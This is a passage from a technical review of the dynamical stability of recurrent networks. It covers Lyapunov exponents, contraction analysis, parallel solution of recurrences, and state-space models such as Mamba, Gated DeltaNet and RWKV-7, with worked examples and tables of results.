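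Full-FORCE produced the most negative largest exponent, and its remaining exponents fell faster towards −1 per time constant. Networks trained for the same output can therefore differ in how quickly they recover from small disturbances. Vogt and colleagues, summarising the same comparison, describe the largest, smallest and mean exponents as the same and only the spread as smaller under full-FORCE. The two accounts conflict on the largest exponent, which matters most for stability.

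A trained network can also remain chaotic except where a task requires stability. In 2013, Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano started a chaotic network with a brief input pulse, recorded the activity that followed, and then trained the recurrent weights so that each unit reproduced its own recorded activity. After training, the network returned to this trajectory when perturbed, while activity elsewhere in the state space remained chaotic.

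A single long-run exponent poorly describes a network that is stable along its trained trajectory but chaotic afterward. Suppose the trained trajectory lasts 300 steps with a finite-time exponent of −0.01 per step, and the network then returns to chaos with an exponent of 0.05 per step. A small perturbation shrinks to 5% of its size by the end of the trajectory but returns to its original size 60 steps later. An average over a very long run would be close to 0.05 and would not show the stable period. To show that the training worked, researchers need to measure finite-time exponents along the trained trajectory and also test perturbations of realistic size.

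### Gated networks without input

Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht showed in 2016 that LSTMs and GRUs can be chaotic without input. Engelken and colleagues computed all 400 exponents of random LSTMs with 200 units and no input, gradually raising the forget-gate bias so that the cells kept more of their contents. The chaos weakened, with both the largest exponent and the entropy rate falling. But the attractor dimension rose, because the first half of the spectrum moved towards zero, and the many exponents just below zero did little to offset the few positive ones.

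Laurent and von Brecht also designed a gated network that cannot be chaotic without input. Its update is

$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(W x_t),$$

where the gates $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the previous state and the input. When the input is zero, the second term disappears. Each unit then moves closer to zero at every step, because tanh never increases the size of a number and the gate reduces it further. At rest, the exponents are the logarithms of the gate values $\theta$, so gates close to 1 still allow a long memory. This network was about as accurate as an LSTM at predicting words, which suggests that the task does not require the ability to generate chaos.

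The guarantee does not extend to a network that is reading text. Since $\eta_t$ depends on the previous state, the step Jacobian contains a term

$$\mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(Wx_t)\odot\eta_t\odot(1-\eta_t)\big)\,U_\eta,$$

where $U_\eta$ holds the weights from the state to that gate. For a single unit with a weight of 8, a gate at one half and an input that drives $\tanh(Wx_t)$ close to 1, this term alone is about 2. A perturbation can therefore double in that step.

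Conversely, an LSTM that is chaotic without input may be stable on text, because fluctuating input tends to suppress chaos. A spectrum measured without input therefore does not show whether the same network is stable when it processes text.

### Networks that imitate a chaotic system

When researchers train a network to reproduce a known chaotic system, they can compare the network's exponents with the system's. The Lorenz system at its usual settings has exponents of about 0.906, 0 and −14.57 per unit of time, so a network that advances the system by 0.01 time units per step should have exponents near 0.0091, 0 and −0.146 per step when it runs freely.

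The positive exponent tests whether the network separates nearby states at the right rate, and the zero exponent tests whether a small displacement along the trajectory neither grows nor shrinks on average. The strongly negative exponent is much harder to learn because nearly all the training data lie on a very thin attractor and contain little information about how fast a state returns to it from outside. In 2017, Jaideep Pathak and colleagues compared the exponents of the Lorenz system with those of reservoir networks, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The networks matched the positive and zero exponents much more closely than the negative one.

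A network with more than three state dimensions also has exponents with no counterpart in the Lorenz system. They describe how quickly the network returns to the part of its state space that it uses to imitate the Lorenz system. These extra exponents can distort other quantities, such as the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, which is 2.06 for the Lorenz attractor but 2.18 for the network if its third exponent is −5 per unit of time. The largest exponent and the entropy rate are safer to compare, provided the extra exponents are all negative.

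For real data there are usually no correct exponents to check the computed ones against. *Contrastive and Multi-Task Learning on Noisy Brain Signals with Nonlinear Dynamical Signatures* (Ghosh, Dietrich and Monfared, 2026) fitted piecewise-linear networks with a 16-dimensional state to recordings of electrical brain activity and computed all 16 exponents. It used their sum and the largest exponent to label recordings as chaotic or non-chaotic. A negative sum indicates an attractor, and a positive largest exponent then indicates chaos.

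Ghosh and colleagues found that these labels agreed closely with those from a separate method, which grouped the recordings by two measures of entropy. This agreement is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because the entropy method treated the group with the lower average entropy as chaotic, although chaotic signals are usually less regular than periodic ones, and neither method could be checked against verified labels. The exponents describe the fitted network, and they apply to the brain only to the extent that the network reproduces its dynamics.

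### Looped language models

Some recent language models apply the same stack of layers several times before they produce the next token. These looped models are recurrent in depth. Their state is the set of internal vectors for all the tokens in the prompt, and one step is one pass through the stack. Since the prompt and the weights stay the same, each pass applies the same map. Researchers can therefore apply the theory of Lyapunov exponents without assumptions about the statistics of a text, and can test directly whether the state converges to a fixed point with further passes.

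Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four such models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far the state after each pass was from the state after 128 passes. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama adapted for looping settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer approached its own fixed point, so the internal vectors follow the same closed path on every pass. The stability of this cycle does not depend on which layer one treats as its start, because the Jacobian of the whole loop is a product of matrices, and reordering such a product cyclically does not change its eigenvalues.

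The three models that settled also receive the original input again on every pass. Blayney and colleagues explain the stabilising effect by splitting the update into a linear part $A$, which carries the state over from the previous pass, and a nonlinear part, which contains the attention and feedforward layers. Without repeated input, $A$ is the identity, so the linear part carries perturbations forward unchanged. When the input is repeated, $A$ is a learned matrix, and its spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three adapted models. On its own, the linear part would then roughly halve a perturbation on each pass. These values omit the derivatives of the nonlinear part, so they are not Lyapunov exponents.

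A controlled experiment that varied the stability of the linear part gives stronger evidence that this part matters than a correlation across models that differ in many ways. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number replaced $A$, with an average of 8 passes and at most 16. When that number was 0.25, the state and the quality of the predictions remained stable well beyond 16 passes. When it was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions became worse.

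A network that eventually settles can still be chaotic beforehand. Clark describes a 2026 preprint by Jeffrey Lai, Anthony Bao, John Quinn and William Gilpin, *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, which suggests that looped models become transiently chaotic on harder tasks. According to this account, the model's state lingers near unstable states that correspond to almost correct solutions before it settles.

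This is compatible with the convergence that Blayney and colleagues observed. Suppose a small difference between two runs grows at a rate of 0.1 per pass for 50 passes, then decays at a rate of 0.5. It grows 148-fold, then returns to its original size after ten more passes, and the long-run exponent is −0.5. But if the enlarged difference crosses a basin boundary during the first 50 passes, the two runs settle on different answers. A few such cases could easily go unnoticed in distances averaged over many problems. Finite-time exponents for individual problems, grouped by difficulty, would test the suggestion more directly.

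### Common findings and network size

In these studies, training moves the largest exponent towards a value that suits the task. Whether it rises or falls depends on where it starts: it rose from below in the character LSTMs and fell from above in the networks that learned a sine wave. A network that imitates the Lorenz system needs a positive exponent, while a looped model that should settle on an answer needs a negative one. An exponent close to zero is an advantage mainly when a task requires long memory.

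The evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards. The largest model with a measured spectrum was the two-layer LSTM, which had 3,000 hidden units and 66 million weights before pruning. The character LSTMs had 512 units, the networks in the comparison of learning algorithms had 500, and the network fitted to brain recordings had a 16-dimensional state. The looped models are much larger (Ouro has 1.4 billion parameters), but the evidence for their stability is mainly distances between states and the spectral radii of their linear parts.

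The state of a looped model has 400,000 dimensions when the prompt has 200 tokens and each token has 2,000 numbers, so only the leading exponents are feasible to compute. Measuring them for different prompts and different numbers of passes would show whether the patterns found in small networks also hold in large ones.

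## Contraction analysis

Researchers use contraction analysis to try to prove that perturbations must decay on every run, whatever the starting state and inputs. The proof needs a bound on every step Jacobian that could occur. The exponents in the previous section describe only observed runs, so a network can have a negative largest exponent on every text in a test set and still amplify perturbations on the next text. Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit the term to Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, who set out the method in 1998.

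### The condition and the bound

If every singular value of every possible step Jacobian is at most some number $r < 1$, each step multiplies the size of any perturbation by at most $r$. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* notes that for a map that doesn't change between steps, this is the classical contraction mapping theorem. A network can fail this test because of transient growth, even if perturbations soon decay. Contraction analysis therefore involves searching for units of measurement in which this growth disappears.

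Let $\Theta_t$ be an invertible matrix, which may depend on the step and the state, and measure a perturbation $u_t$ by the length of $w_t = \Theta_t u_t$. The matrix $\Theta_t^{\top}\Theta_t$ is the metric. In the new units, the step Jacobian is

$$F_t = \Theta_t(h_t)\, J_t\, \Theta_{t-1}(h_{t-1})^{-1}.$$

The network is contracting if there are numbers $r < 1$ and $0 < a \le b$ such that, for all states and inputs,

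$$\sigma_1(F_t) \le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad a\|u\| \le \|\Theta_t u\| \le b\|u\| \ \text{ for every } u.$$

Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give essentially this condition, following Lohmiller and Slotine. They write both matrices as functions of the old state, but the next step of the argument only works if the first is evaluated at the new state.

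Since $w_t = F_t w_{t-1}$, the length of $w_t$ is at most $r^t$ times the length of $w_0$. Converting back to the original units costs at most a factor of $b$ at the start and $1/a$ at the end, so

$$\|u_t\| \le \frac{b}{a}\, r^t\, \|u_0\|.$$

The rate $r$ limits the long-run decay, and the constant $b/a$ limits any overshoot before it.

The limits $a$ and $b$ are needed because, without them, the measured difference could shrink while the actual difference grows. For example, the update $h_t = 2h_{t-1}$ doubles every difference, but the measured difference halves if the unit of length quadruples at each step. Tran and colleagues point out that Lohmiller and Slotine's definition does not state both limits explicitly. They also prove a converse, that if a differentiable system satisfies a bound of this kind from every starting time and for every pair of starting states, a suitable metric exists,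 though it may be difficult to find.

The same bound covers perturbations of any size. A straight line between two states can be divided into tiny pieces. The network maps the line to a curve and shortens every piece by at least the factor $r$ in the chosen metric. The distance between the two ends cannot exceed the length of the curve, so this distance obeys the same bound.

If the contraction condition holds only in part of the state space, the whole curve joining two runs has to stay in that part. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, warns that keeping only the two runs there is not enough. A convex region that the dynamics map into itself is sufficient. For the unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, the states from 0.7 to 1 form such a region. The slope of the update is at most 0.43 there, so any push that leaves the unit above 0.7 shrinks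 to at most 0.43 of its size with each step. No such guarantee can cover the unit's whole range, because it has two stable resting states.

### A worked example

Consider two tanh units with recurrent weights

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular value is 2.12, so the simple test fails. Now multiply the second coordinate by 10, which means $\Theta = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$. The rescaled matrix is

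$$\Theta V \Theta^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a largest singular value of 0.61. The network therefore contracts at a rate of 0.61 for every input, and no perturbation can exceed 10 times its initial length.

The calculation used only $V$, although the step Jacobian is $D_t V$, where $D_t$ holds the tanh slopes. Diagonal matrices commute, so

$$\Theta D_t V \Theta^{-1} = D_t\,(\Theta V \Theta^{-1}),$$

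and since every slope lies between 0 and 1, $D_t$ cannot increase any length. This argument fails if $\Theta$ mixes the coordinates. The fifth section's example with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2) has eigenvalues of zero, so a suitable non-diagonal metric makes that matrix contract as fast as one likes. Yet an input that saturates only the second unit makes perturbations double. No diagonal rescaling could have suggested otherwise, because it leaves the entry of 2 on the diagonal unchanged.

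The choice of scale affects the two parts of the bound in opposite ways.

| Second coordinate multiplied by | Rate $r$ | Constant $b/a$ | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.93 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.00051 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 100 | 3.5 | 0.00014 |

The true worst case is 0.63 after 5 steps and 0.00008 after 20. It occurs when no unit saturates, because all the weights are non-negative and smaller slopes can only reduce the entries of the Jacobian product. The largest actual overshoot is 2.12, at the first step. A proof of contraction therefore gives a valid upper bound, but one that may be several times too high.

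### Exponents and the echo state property

The bound implies that the largest Lyapunov exponent is at most $\ln r$ on every run, or −0.49 in the example. A negative exponent does not imply the bound, as two examples show. The unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has an exponent of −1.79 at each resting state, but two runs that start on opposite sides of zero never meet. The exponent is also negative in the coin-toss example in the third section, but the factor of 1.2 may come up any number of times in a row, so no constant limits the overshoot.

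In reservoir networks, the corresponding idea is the echo state property, which means that after a long enough input, the network's state depends on the input history and not on its initial state. A contracting network has this property for every input sequence. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, trace the simple test, $\sigma_1(V) < 1$ for tanh units, to Herbert Jaeger in 2001 and the diagonal rescaling to Michael Buehner and Peter Young in 2006.

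A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee the echo state property. For example, the recurrent weight matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2) has a spectral radius of 0. A constant input of −10 to the second unit holds it at almost exactly −1. If the first unit receives a constant input of 2, it then follows $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ and can settle at 0.96 or −0.96, depending on its starting state, so the echo state property fails for this input.

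### Stable recurrent models

Whether contraction makes a trained network less useful is an empirical question. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) define a network as stable if there is some $r < 1$ such that, for every input, one step multiplies the Euclidean distance between any two states by at most $r$. This is contraction in Euclidean distance. A tanh network is stable if $\sigma_1(V) < 1$, so after each training update Miller and Hardt reduced any singular value of $V$ that had reached 1.

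Their condition for LSTMs treats the hidden and cell vectors together as the state. It depends on the largest value $f$ that any forget gate can take, and limits the sum of absolute weights in each row of the four recurrent matrices:

- below $1 - f$ for the input and output gates
- at most $(1 - f)/4$ for the candidate
- below $(1 - f)^2$ for the forget gate

With $f = 0.9$, the limit for the forget gate is 0.01, so in an LSTM with 512 units the gate's recurrent weights would have to average less than 0.00002 in size. The proof shows that the largest component of the difference between two states shrinks at every step. Its Euclidean length can still grow at first, so Miller and Hardt apply their definition of stability to blocks of several steps. For 512 units, the constant in the general bound is at most 32, the square root of the 1,024 state dimensions.

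One comparison of recurrent networks with and without stability constraints used a single recurrent layer and plain gradient descent. The training settings were chosen to suit the unconstrained networks and were not retuned for the stable ones.

| Task and measure | Tanh network, unconstrained | Tanh network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
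| Labelling words in airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Wikitext-2 words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Penn Treebank characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Constraining the tanh networks to be stable barely reduced their performance, but they were much weaker language models than the unconstrained LSTMs. Miller and Hardt call the language-modelling gap between stable and unconstrained LSTMs small. In character-level modelling, however, the constraint removed the LSTM's entire advantage over a tanh network.

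They argue that the strict condition is responsible, not contraction itself. To test this, they fed the unconstrained LSTMs real text and used gradient ascent to search for pairs of states that would move apart over a block of steps. For blocks of about 80 characters, or about 100 words, even the worst pairs they found moved closer together. This suggests that ordinary LSTMs contract on typical text, but only over long blocks. The result isn't a proof, because gradient ascent may miss the worst pair, and the test didn't cover unusual inputs.

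Contraction also limits how much of the past a network can use. Suppose that inputs can contribute at most $B$ to the length of the state at each step. The state is then never longer than $B/(1-r)$, so starting again from zero $k$ steps ago changes the present state by at most $r^k B/(1-r)$. To keep this change below $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(B/((1-r)\epsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/r)}.$$

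For $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $k$ is 66 steps at $r = 0.9$ and 917 at $r = 0.99$. A feed-forward network that reads only the last $k$ inputs can therefore replace the recurrent one. Miller and Hardt prove that training the two networks also gives them nearly the same weights if the learning rate decreases in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates.

Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice. In their experiments, gradients vanished in unconstrained networks too, and longer input windows brought diminishing returns. The models were small, and most of the useful information in their tasks was recent. They acknowledge that similar results for stable and unstable networks mean either that the task needs no long-term memory or that the unstable network does not have it. Short sequences were an exception,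 since unstable networks trained on the chorales with short windows, which had one-step stretching factors of about 3.5, did better than stable ones. This advantage disappeared with longer windows.

### Assembling contracting networks

Connecting two stable networks can produce an unstable one. Kozachkov and colleagues looked for connections that always preserve contraction in continuous-time networks. In these networks, a small perturbation $u$ obeys $du/dt = Ju$, so its squared length changes at the rate $2u^{\top}Ju$, which depends only on the symmetric part of $J$. The continuous-time theorem in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) therefore limits the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, after a change of units. If that eigenvalue is at most $-\alpha$, all runs converge exponentially at rate $\alpha$.

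Suppose that two networks contract in ordinary units. If $L_{12}$ carries signals from the second to the first, use $L_{21} = -L_{12}^{\top}$ for the return connection. The two connections add

$$u_1^{\top}L_{12}u_2 + u_2^{\top}L_{21}u_1 = 0$$

to the rate of change, however strong they are. For networks with different metrics $M_i$, Kozachkov and colleagues generalise this rule to

$$L_{ij} = B_{ij} - M_i^{-1}B_{ji}^{\top}M_j,$$

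where training can choose the matrices $B_{ij}$ freely. The combined network contracts too, so it can serve as a component of a larger one. One-way connections also preserve contraction.

The cancellation depends on continuous time. Two units that each decay at a rate of 0.5 and influence each other with strengths 1 and −1 spiral towards zero. Simulating them with Euler steps of length 1 uses the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5), which stretches every perturbation by a factor of 1.12. Perturbations decay only if the steps are shorter than 0.8. The rule therefore cannot be copied directly into an ordinary network that updates in discrete steps.

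Kozachkov and colleagues had their assemblies classify images after receiving them one pixel at a time. In their best design, the networks inside the assembly were random, sparse and fixed, and training adjusted only the input weights, the output weights and the connections between networks. An assembly of sixteen 32-unit networks, with 3.3% of their internal weights non-zero, reached 96.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with the pixels in a scrambled order and 65.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its mean accuracies over repeated runs were 96.9% and 64.7%. The published figures for an LSTM were 92.7% and 59.7%.

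A contracting network can evidently use information spread over hundreds of steps if its rate is close enough to 1. But S4, a much larger model with a linear state update, reached 91.1% on the photographs. As a control, Kozachkov and colleagues removed the constraint on the connections in a similar assembly, and accuracy on the scrambled digits fell from 96.7% to 47.0%. This is good evidence that the constraint helps to train this design, but other networks may not benefit equally, since an LSTM trains well without it.

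### What contraction rules out

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states that, under a constant input, a contracting system has exactly one resting state and every run converges to it. A contracting network therefore cannot hold several stable memories under the same input.

Contraction rules out the one-bit memory of Bengio and colleagues, because that memory needs a recurrent weight above 1 and contraction requires a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.99, runs of a single tanh unit that start at 0.8 and −0.8 can differ by at most 0.00007 after 1,000 steps. With a contraction rate closer to 1, the difference can shrink more slowly, but it still approaches zero.

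A contracting network can still reach different states from different inputs, so its state can represent recent inputs. It can also have stable memories if the guarantee holds within each of several separate regions, as in the example of the unit above 0.7. Each region then holds one memory, and the proof covers only perturbations that keep the state inside that region.

Feeding a network's outputs back as inputs removes the contraction guarantee. The unit $h_t = \tanh(0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$ contracts at a rate of 0.5 for every fixed input sequence. If its output is fed back as $x_t = 1.5h_{t-1}$, the update becomes $\tanh(2h_{t-1})$, which has two stable states. A proof of contraction for a language model reading a given text therefore does not apply when the same model generates text.

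### Solving a recurrence in parallel

Contraction also has a computational benefit. A recurrent network normally computes its states one after another, which makes poor use of a graphics processor. Two groups of researchers introduced a parallel alternative in 2023, known as DEER or DeepPCR:

1. Guess the whole sequence of states.
2. At each step, compare the guessed state with the one that the network would compute from its predecessor. The difference is the residual.
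3. Linearise the update around the guess, and solve the resulting linear recurrence for a correction with a parallel scan.
4. Repeat until the residuals are negligible.

With enough processors, the time for one round grows logarithmically with the sequence length $T$. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) shows that the method needs at most $T$ rounds, but it saves time only if it needs far fewer.

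Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, relate the difficulty to the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. An error in the state at one step reaches later steps through the Jacobian product, so in a chaotic network a tiny residual can hide a large error. They assume that the largest singular value of every product over $k$ steps lies between $\beta e^{\lambda k}$ and $\alpha e^{\lambda k}$. The smallest singular value $s$ of the matrix that converts errors in the states into residuals then satisfies

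$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda}-1}{e^{\lambda T}-1} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{e^{-\lambda(T-1)}}{\beta},\, 1\right).$$

For $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, $s$ is at least 0.049 when $\lambda = -0.05$, and a longer sequence would not lower this bound. When $\lambda = 0.05$, $s$ is at most $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so an error of size 1 in the states may produce a residual far below the rounding error of double precision.

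The upper bound in the assumption is the contraction bound, with constant $\alpha$ and rate $e^{\lambda}$. It has to hold for every sequence of states, including bad guesses, so a negative exponent measured on one run does not establish it. In practice, the method can succeed under weaker conditions. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a particle moving randomly in a landscape with two valleys, where nearby states converge in the valleys but separate on the ridge between them. The exponent was −0.0145, and the number of rounds grew more slowly than the sequence length.

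In random tanh networks run for 1,000 steps, the number of rounds rose sharply where the Lyapunov exponent changed sign. On an H100 GPU, the parallel method took about a tenth as long as sequential computation for stable networks and about ten times as long for chaotic ones.

Gonzalez and colleagues also compared nine chaotic systems with observers, systems that reconstruct a hidden state from partial measurements. The measurements keep correcting an observer, so its errors fade. Each run had 30,000 steps of 0.01 time units.

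| System | Exponent of the system | Rounds | Exponent of its observer | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
| Thomas | 0.01 | 12,747 | −3.07 | 7 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

The sign of the exponent separates the fast cases from the slow ones, but the size of a positive exponent poorly predicts the number of rounds. If the exponents are rates per unit of time, as the Lorenz value suggests, a small perturbation grows about 20-fold over the whole Rössler run and about 400-fold in Chua's circuit, yet Chua's circuit needed far fewer rounds. Temporary growth and the quality of the first guess probably also affect the number of rounds.

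These results give designers a reason to build contraction into a network from the start. Federico Danieli and colleagues used DEER to train a nonlinear recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters, limiting the norms of its weight matrices. Gonzalez and colleagues describe its performance as very strong. DEER's main drawback is memory use, since it works with a full Jacobian for every step. Gonzalez's approximate versions reduce memory use by a factor equal to the state dimension, though they typically need more rounds.

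### Verified metrics

If a network was not built to contract, proving that it does requires finding a metric in which it contracts. Recent methods train a second neural network to produce a metric that varies with the state. Low error at sampled states does not rule out violations between them, so a separate program checks the contraction condition over the whole region.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, do this for systems that update in discrete steps. Their condition compares distances directly and needs no Jacobian. For every state $x$ and every nearby state $y$ in a region that the update $f$ maps into itself,

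$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|_{M(f(x))} \le r\,\|x - y\|_{M(x)},$$

where $\|v\|_M$ stands for $\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}$. It therefore also covers networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The checking program, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed bounds over a box of states and divides the box wherever the bounds are too loose. A common alternative checks a matrix inequality through its principal minors, of which a matrix with 16 rows has 65,535. Li and colleagues report the first verified neural metric for a pendulum under the control of a neural network.

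Preciado studies continuous-time systems and checks the condition on a grid. The condition requires a test function to be at most zero everywhere. If the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, it is enough for the function to be at most $-L\tau$ at every grid point. A metric that fails this check may still be valid, since the margin may be too strict. A constant metric was sufficient for a polynomial test system and for the smallest region of a physical model, so the neural network's flexibility was unnecessary in those cases.

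Most of Preciado's examples have two state dimensions, but a trained recurrent network may have hundreds. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $10^{32}$ in 16. Li and colleagues' method avoids a fixed grid, but the number of boxes can also grow rapidly with dimension. For large networks, constraining the weights during training is still the more practical way to guarantee contraction.

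## State-space and gated linear models

In each layer of a state-space model such as Mamba, perturbations to the state are guaranteed to decay, because the update is linear in the state and multiplies it by factors below 1. The nonlinear parts of the model act only on each token's representation and on the coefficients of the update. Getting a similar guarantee for a nonlinear recurrent network requires constraining its weights or searching for a suitable metric. The linear update also reduces a layer's Jacobian product to one exponential per state dimension, whereas an LSTM's requires the QR algorithm.

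### Diagonal Jacobians and half-lives

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the design in *Mamba* (2023). A Mamba layer consists of many channels, and each channel keeps a small state, typically of 16 numbers called modes. Mode $i$ follows

$$h_{t,i} = e^{\Delta_t A_i}\, h_{t-1,i} + \Delta_t B_{t,i}\, z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the channel's input. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t > 0$, the write weights $B_t$ and the read weights $C_t$ afresh from each token, and the channel's output is the sum of $C_{t,i}h_{t,i}$ plus a term that bypasses the state. Training fixes $A_i$, which the parametrisation keeps negative. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code uses a simpler write term than the original paper describes. Both versions have the same factor $e^{\Delta_t A_i}$, so the exponents are the same.

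If the layer's input is fixed, the step Jacobian is diagonal. Diagonal matrices commute, so the Jacobian product over $T$ steps multiplies mode $i$ by $e^{A_i(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T)}$, and the exponent is

$$\lambda_i = A_i\,\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean step size. For a finite text, this formula gives the finite-time exponent exactly. There is also no transient growth, because the modes are perpendicular and each one shrinks at every step.

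*Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) gives the standard starting values of $A$ for real-valued models as −1, −2, −3 and so on, down to −16 for 16 modes. Half-lives then depend on the step size as follows.

| $A$ | Mean $\Delta$ | Exponent per token | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 693 |
| −16 | 0.001 | −0.016 | 43 |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 6.9 |
| −16 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.43 |

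A half-life computed from the mean step size can be misleading when $\Delta$ varies strongly between tokens. If $A = -1$ and $\Delta$ is 0.001 for 99 tokens and 5 for the next, the mean is 0.051, which implies a half-life of 14 tokens. But the mode retains 91% of a perturbation over the first 99 tokens, then loses more than 99% of the remainder at the next. A large $\Delta$ both erases more of the earlier state and writes the current token more strongly. Gu and Dao found that $\Delta$ was the most important of the three coefficients to make dependent on the input.

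Mamba-2, a faster successor to Mamba, uses a single value of $A$ for each head, a group of channels that share their decay. All the modes in a head therefore have the same exponent, and when there is no new input, the head's state shrinks without changing direction.

### Rotations and selective erasure

Mamba-3 adds rotation. As Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, write it, each pair of state coordinates has the transition

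$$\rho_t R(\theta_t), \qquad R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

where both the decay factor $\rho_t$ and the angle $\theta_t$ depend on the input. Rotation preserves lengths, so both singular values equal $\rho_t$ and both exponents equal the average of $\ln\rho_t$. The Jacobian product is the product of the decay factors times a rotation through the total angle.

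The rotation angles do not affect the exponents, but they do affect the contents of the state. Suppose that every token writes the same vector of length 1 and that $\rho = 0.99$. Without rotation, the writes line up and the state approaches a length of 100. If the state turns by 0.1 radians per token, the stored writes point in different directions and partly cancel, so the length approaches 10. The half-life is 69 tokens in both cases.

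Lahoti and colleagues also let each update use the previous token's write as well as the current token's. Together with added bias terms, this can replace the short convolution in earlier versions, which mixes each channel's last few inputs. The previous write is part of the state, but it contributes Lyapunov exponents of minus infinity because it lasts only one step.

Other linear models erase selectively. In Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced, the state is a matrix $S$ that stores values under keys:

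$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Before the layer writes the value $v_t$, it removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the state stores under the unit-length key $k_t$. With $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, a perturbation shrinks by the factor $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ along the key and by $\alpha_t$ in perpendicular directions, so it cannot grow within the layer. Because the keys change from token to token and the matrices for different keys generally do not commute, finding all the exponents again requires the QR algorithm.

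The lifetime of a perturbation now depends on how often later keys overlap with it. For random keys in 64 dimensions with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the largest exponent is −0.0060, which gives a half-life of 116 tokens, even though the decay factor alone would preserve the perturbation completely. Real keys aren't random, and a perturbation in a direction that later keys rarely overlap with can last much longer.

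RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, replaces the matrix that multiplies $S_{t-1}$ with

$$\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \kappa_t\kappa_t^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(a_t),$$

where $w_t$ holds separate decay factors, $\kappa_t$ is a unit-length removal key and $a_t$ sets how strongly each coordinate takes part in the removal. This matrix need not be symmetric, and a single step can stretch a perturbation. In two dimensions, with decay factors close to 1, $\kappa = (0.707, 0.707)$ and $a$ close to $(1, 0)$, it is approximately

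$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest singular value is 1.14. Cao's general framework covers both models by treating them as diagonal decay plus a term that may depend on the state. Their exponents include the effect of that second term, so one can't read them off the decay factors as in Mamba.

### Exponents of a whole model

In a stack of Mamba layers, a change in one layer's state alters its output, which alters the step sizes and write weights of every layer above. One can nevertheless derive the exponents of the whole stack under these assumptions:

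- The token sequence is fixed, so the model's outputs do not become its inputs.
- Information passes only upwards through the layers and forwards in time, and no layer uses attention, whose stored keys and values would make the state grow with the text.
- Normalisation acts on each token separately.
- The run is stationary, so that long-run averages exist, and the derivatives that link the layers do not grow exponentially.

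The state of a layer includes the recent inputs that its short convolution still needs, as well as the modes. If the convolution spans four tokens, it stores three earlier inputs per channel. With these stored inputs first and the modes second, the layer's own Jacobian is

$$J_t^{(\ell)} = \begin{pmatrix} S & 0 \\ K_t & D_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

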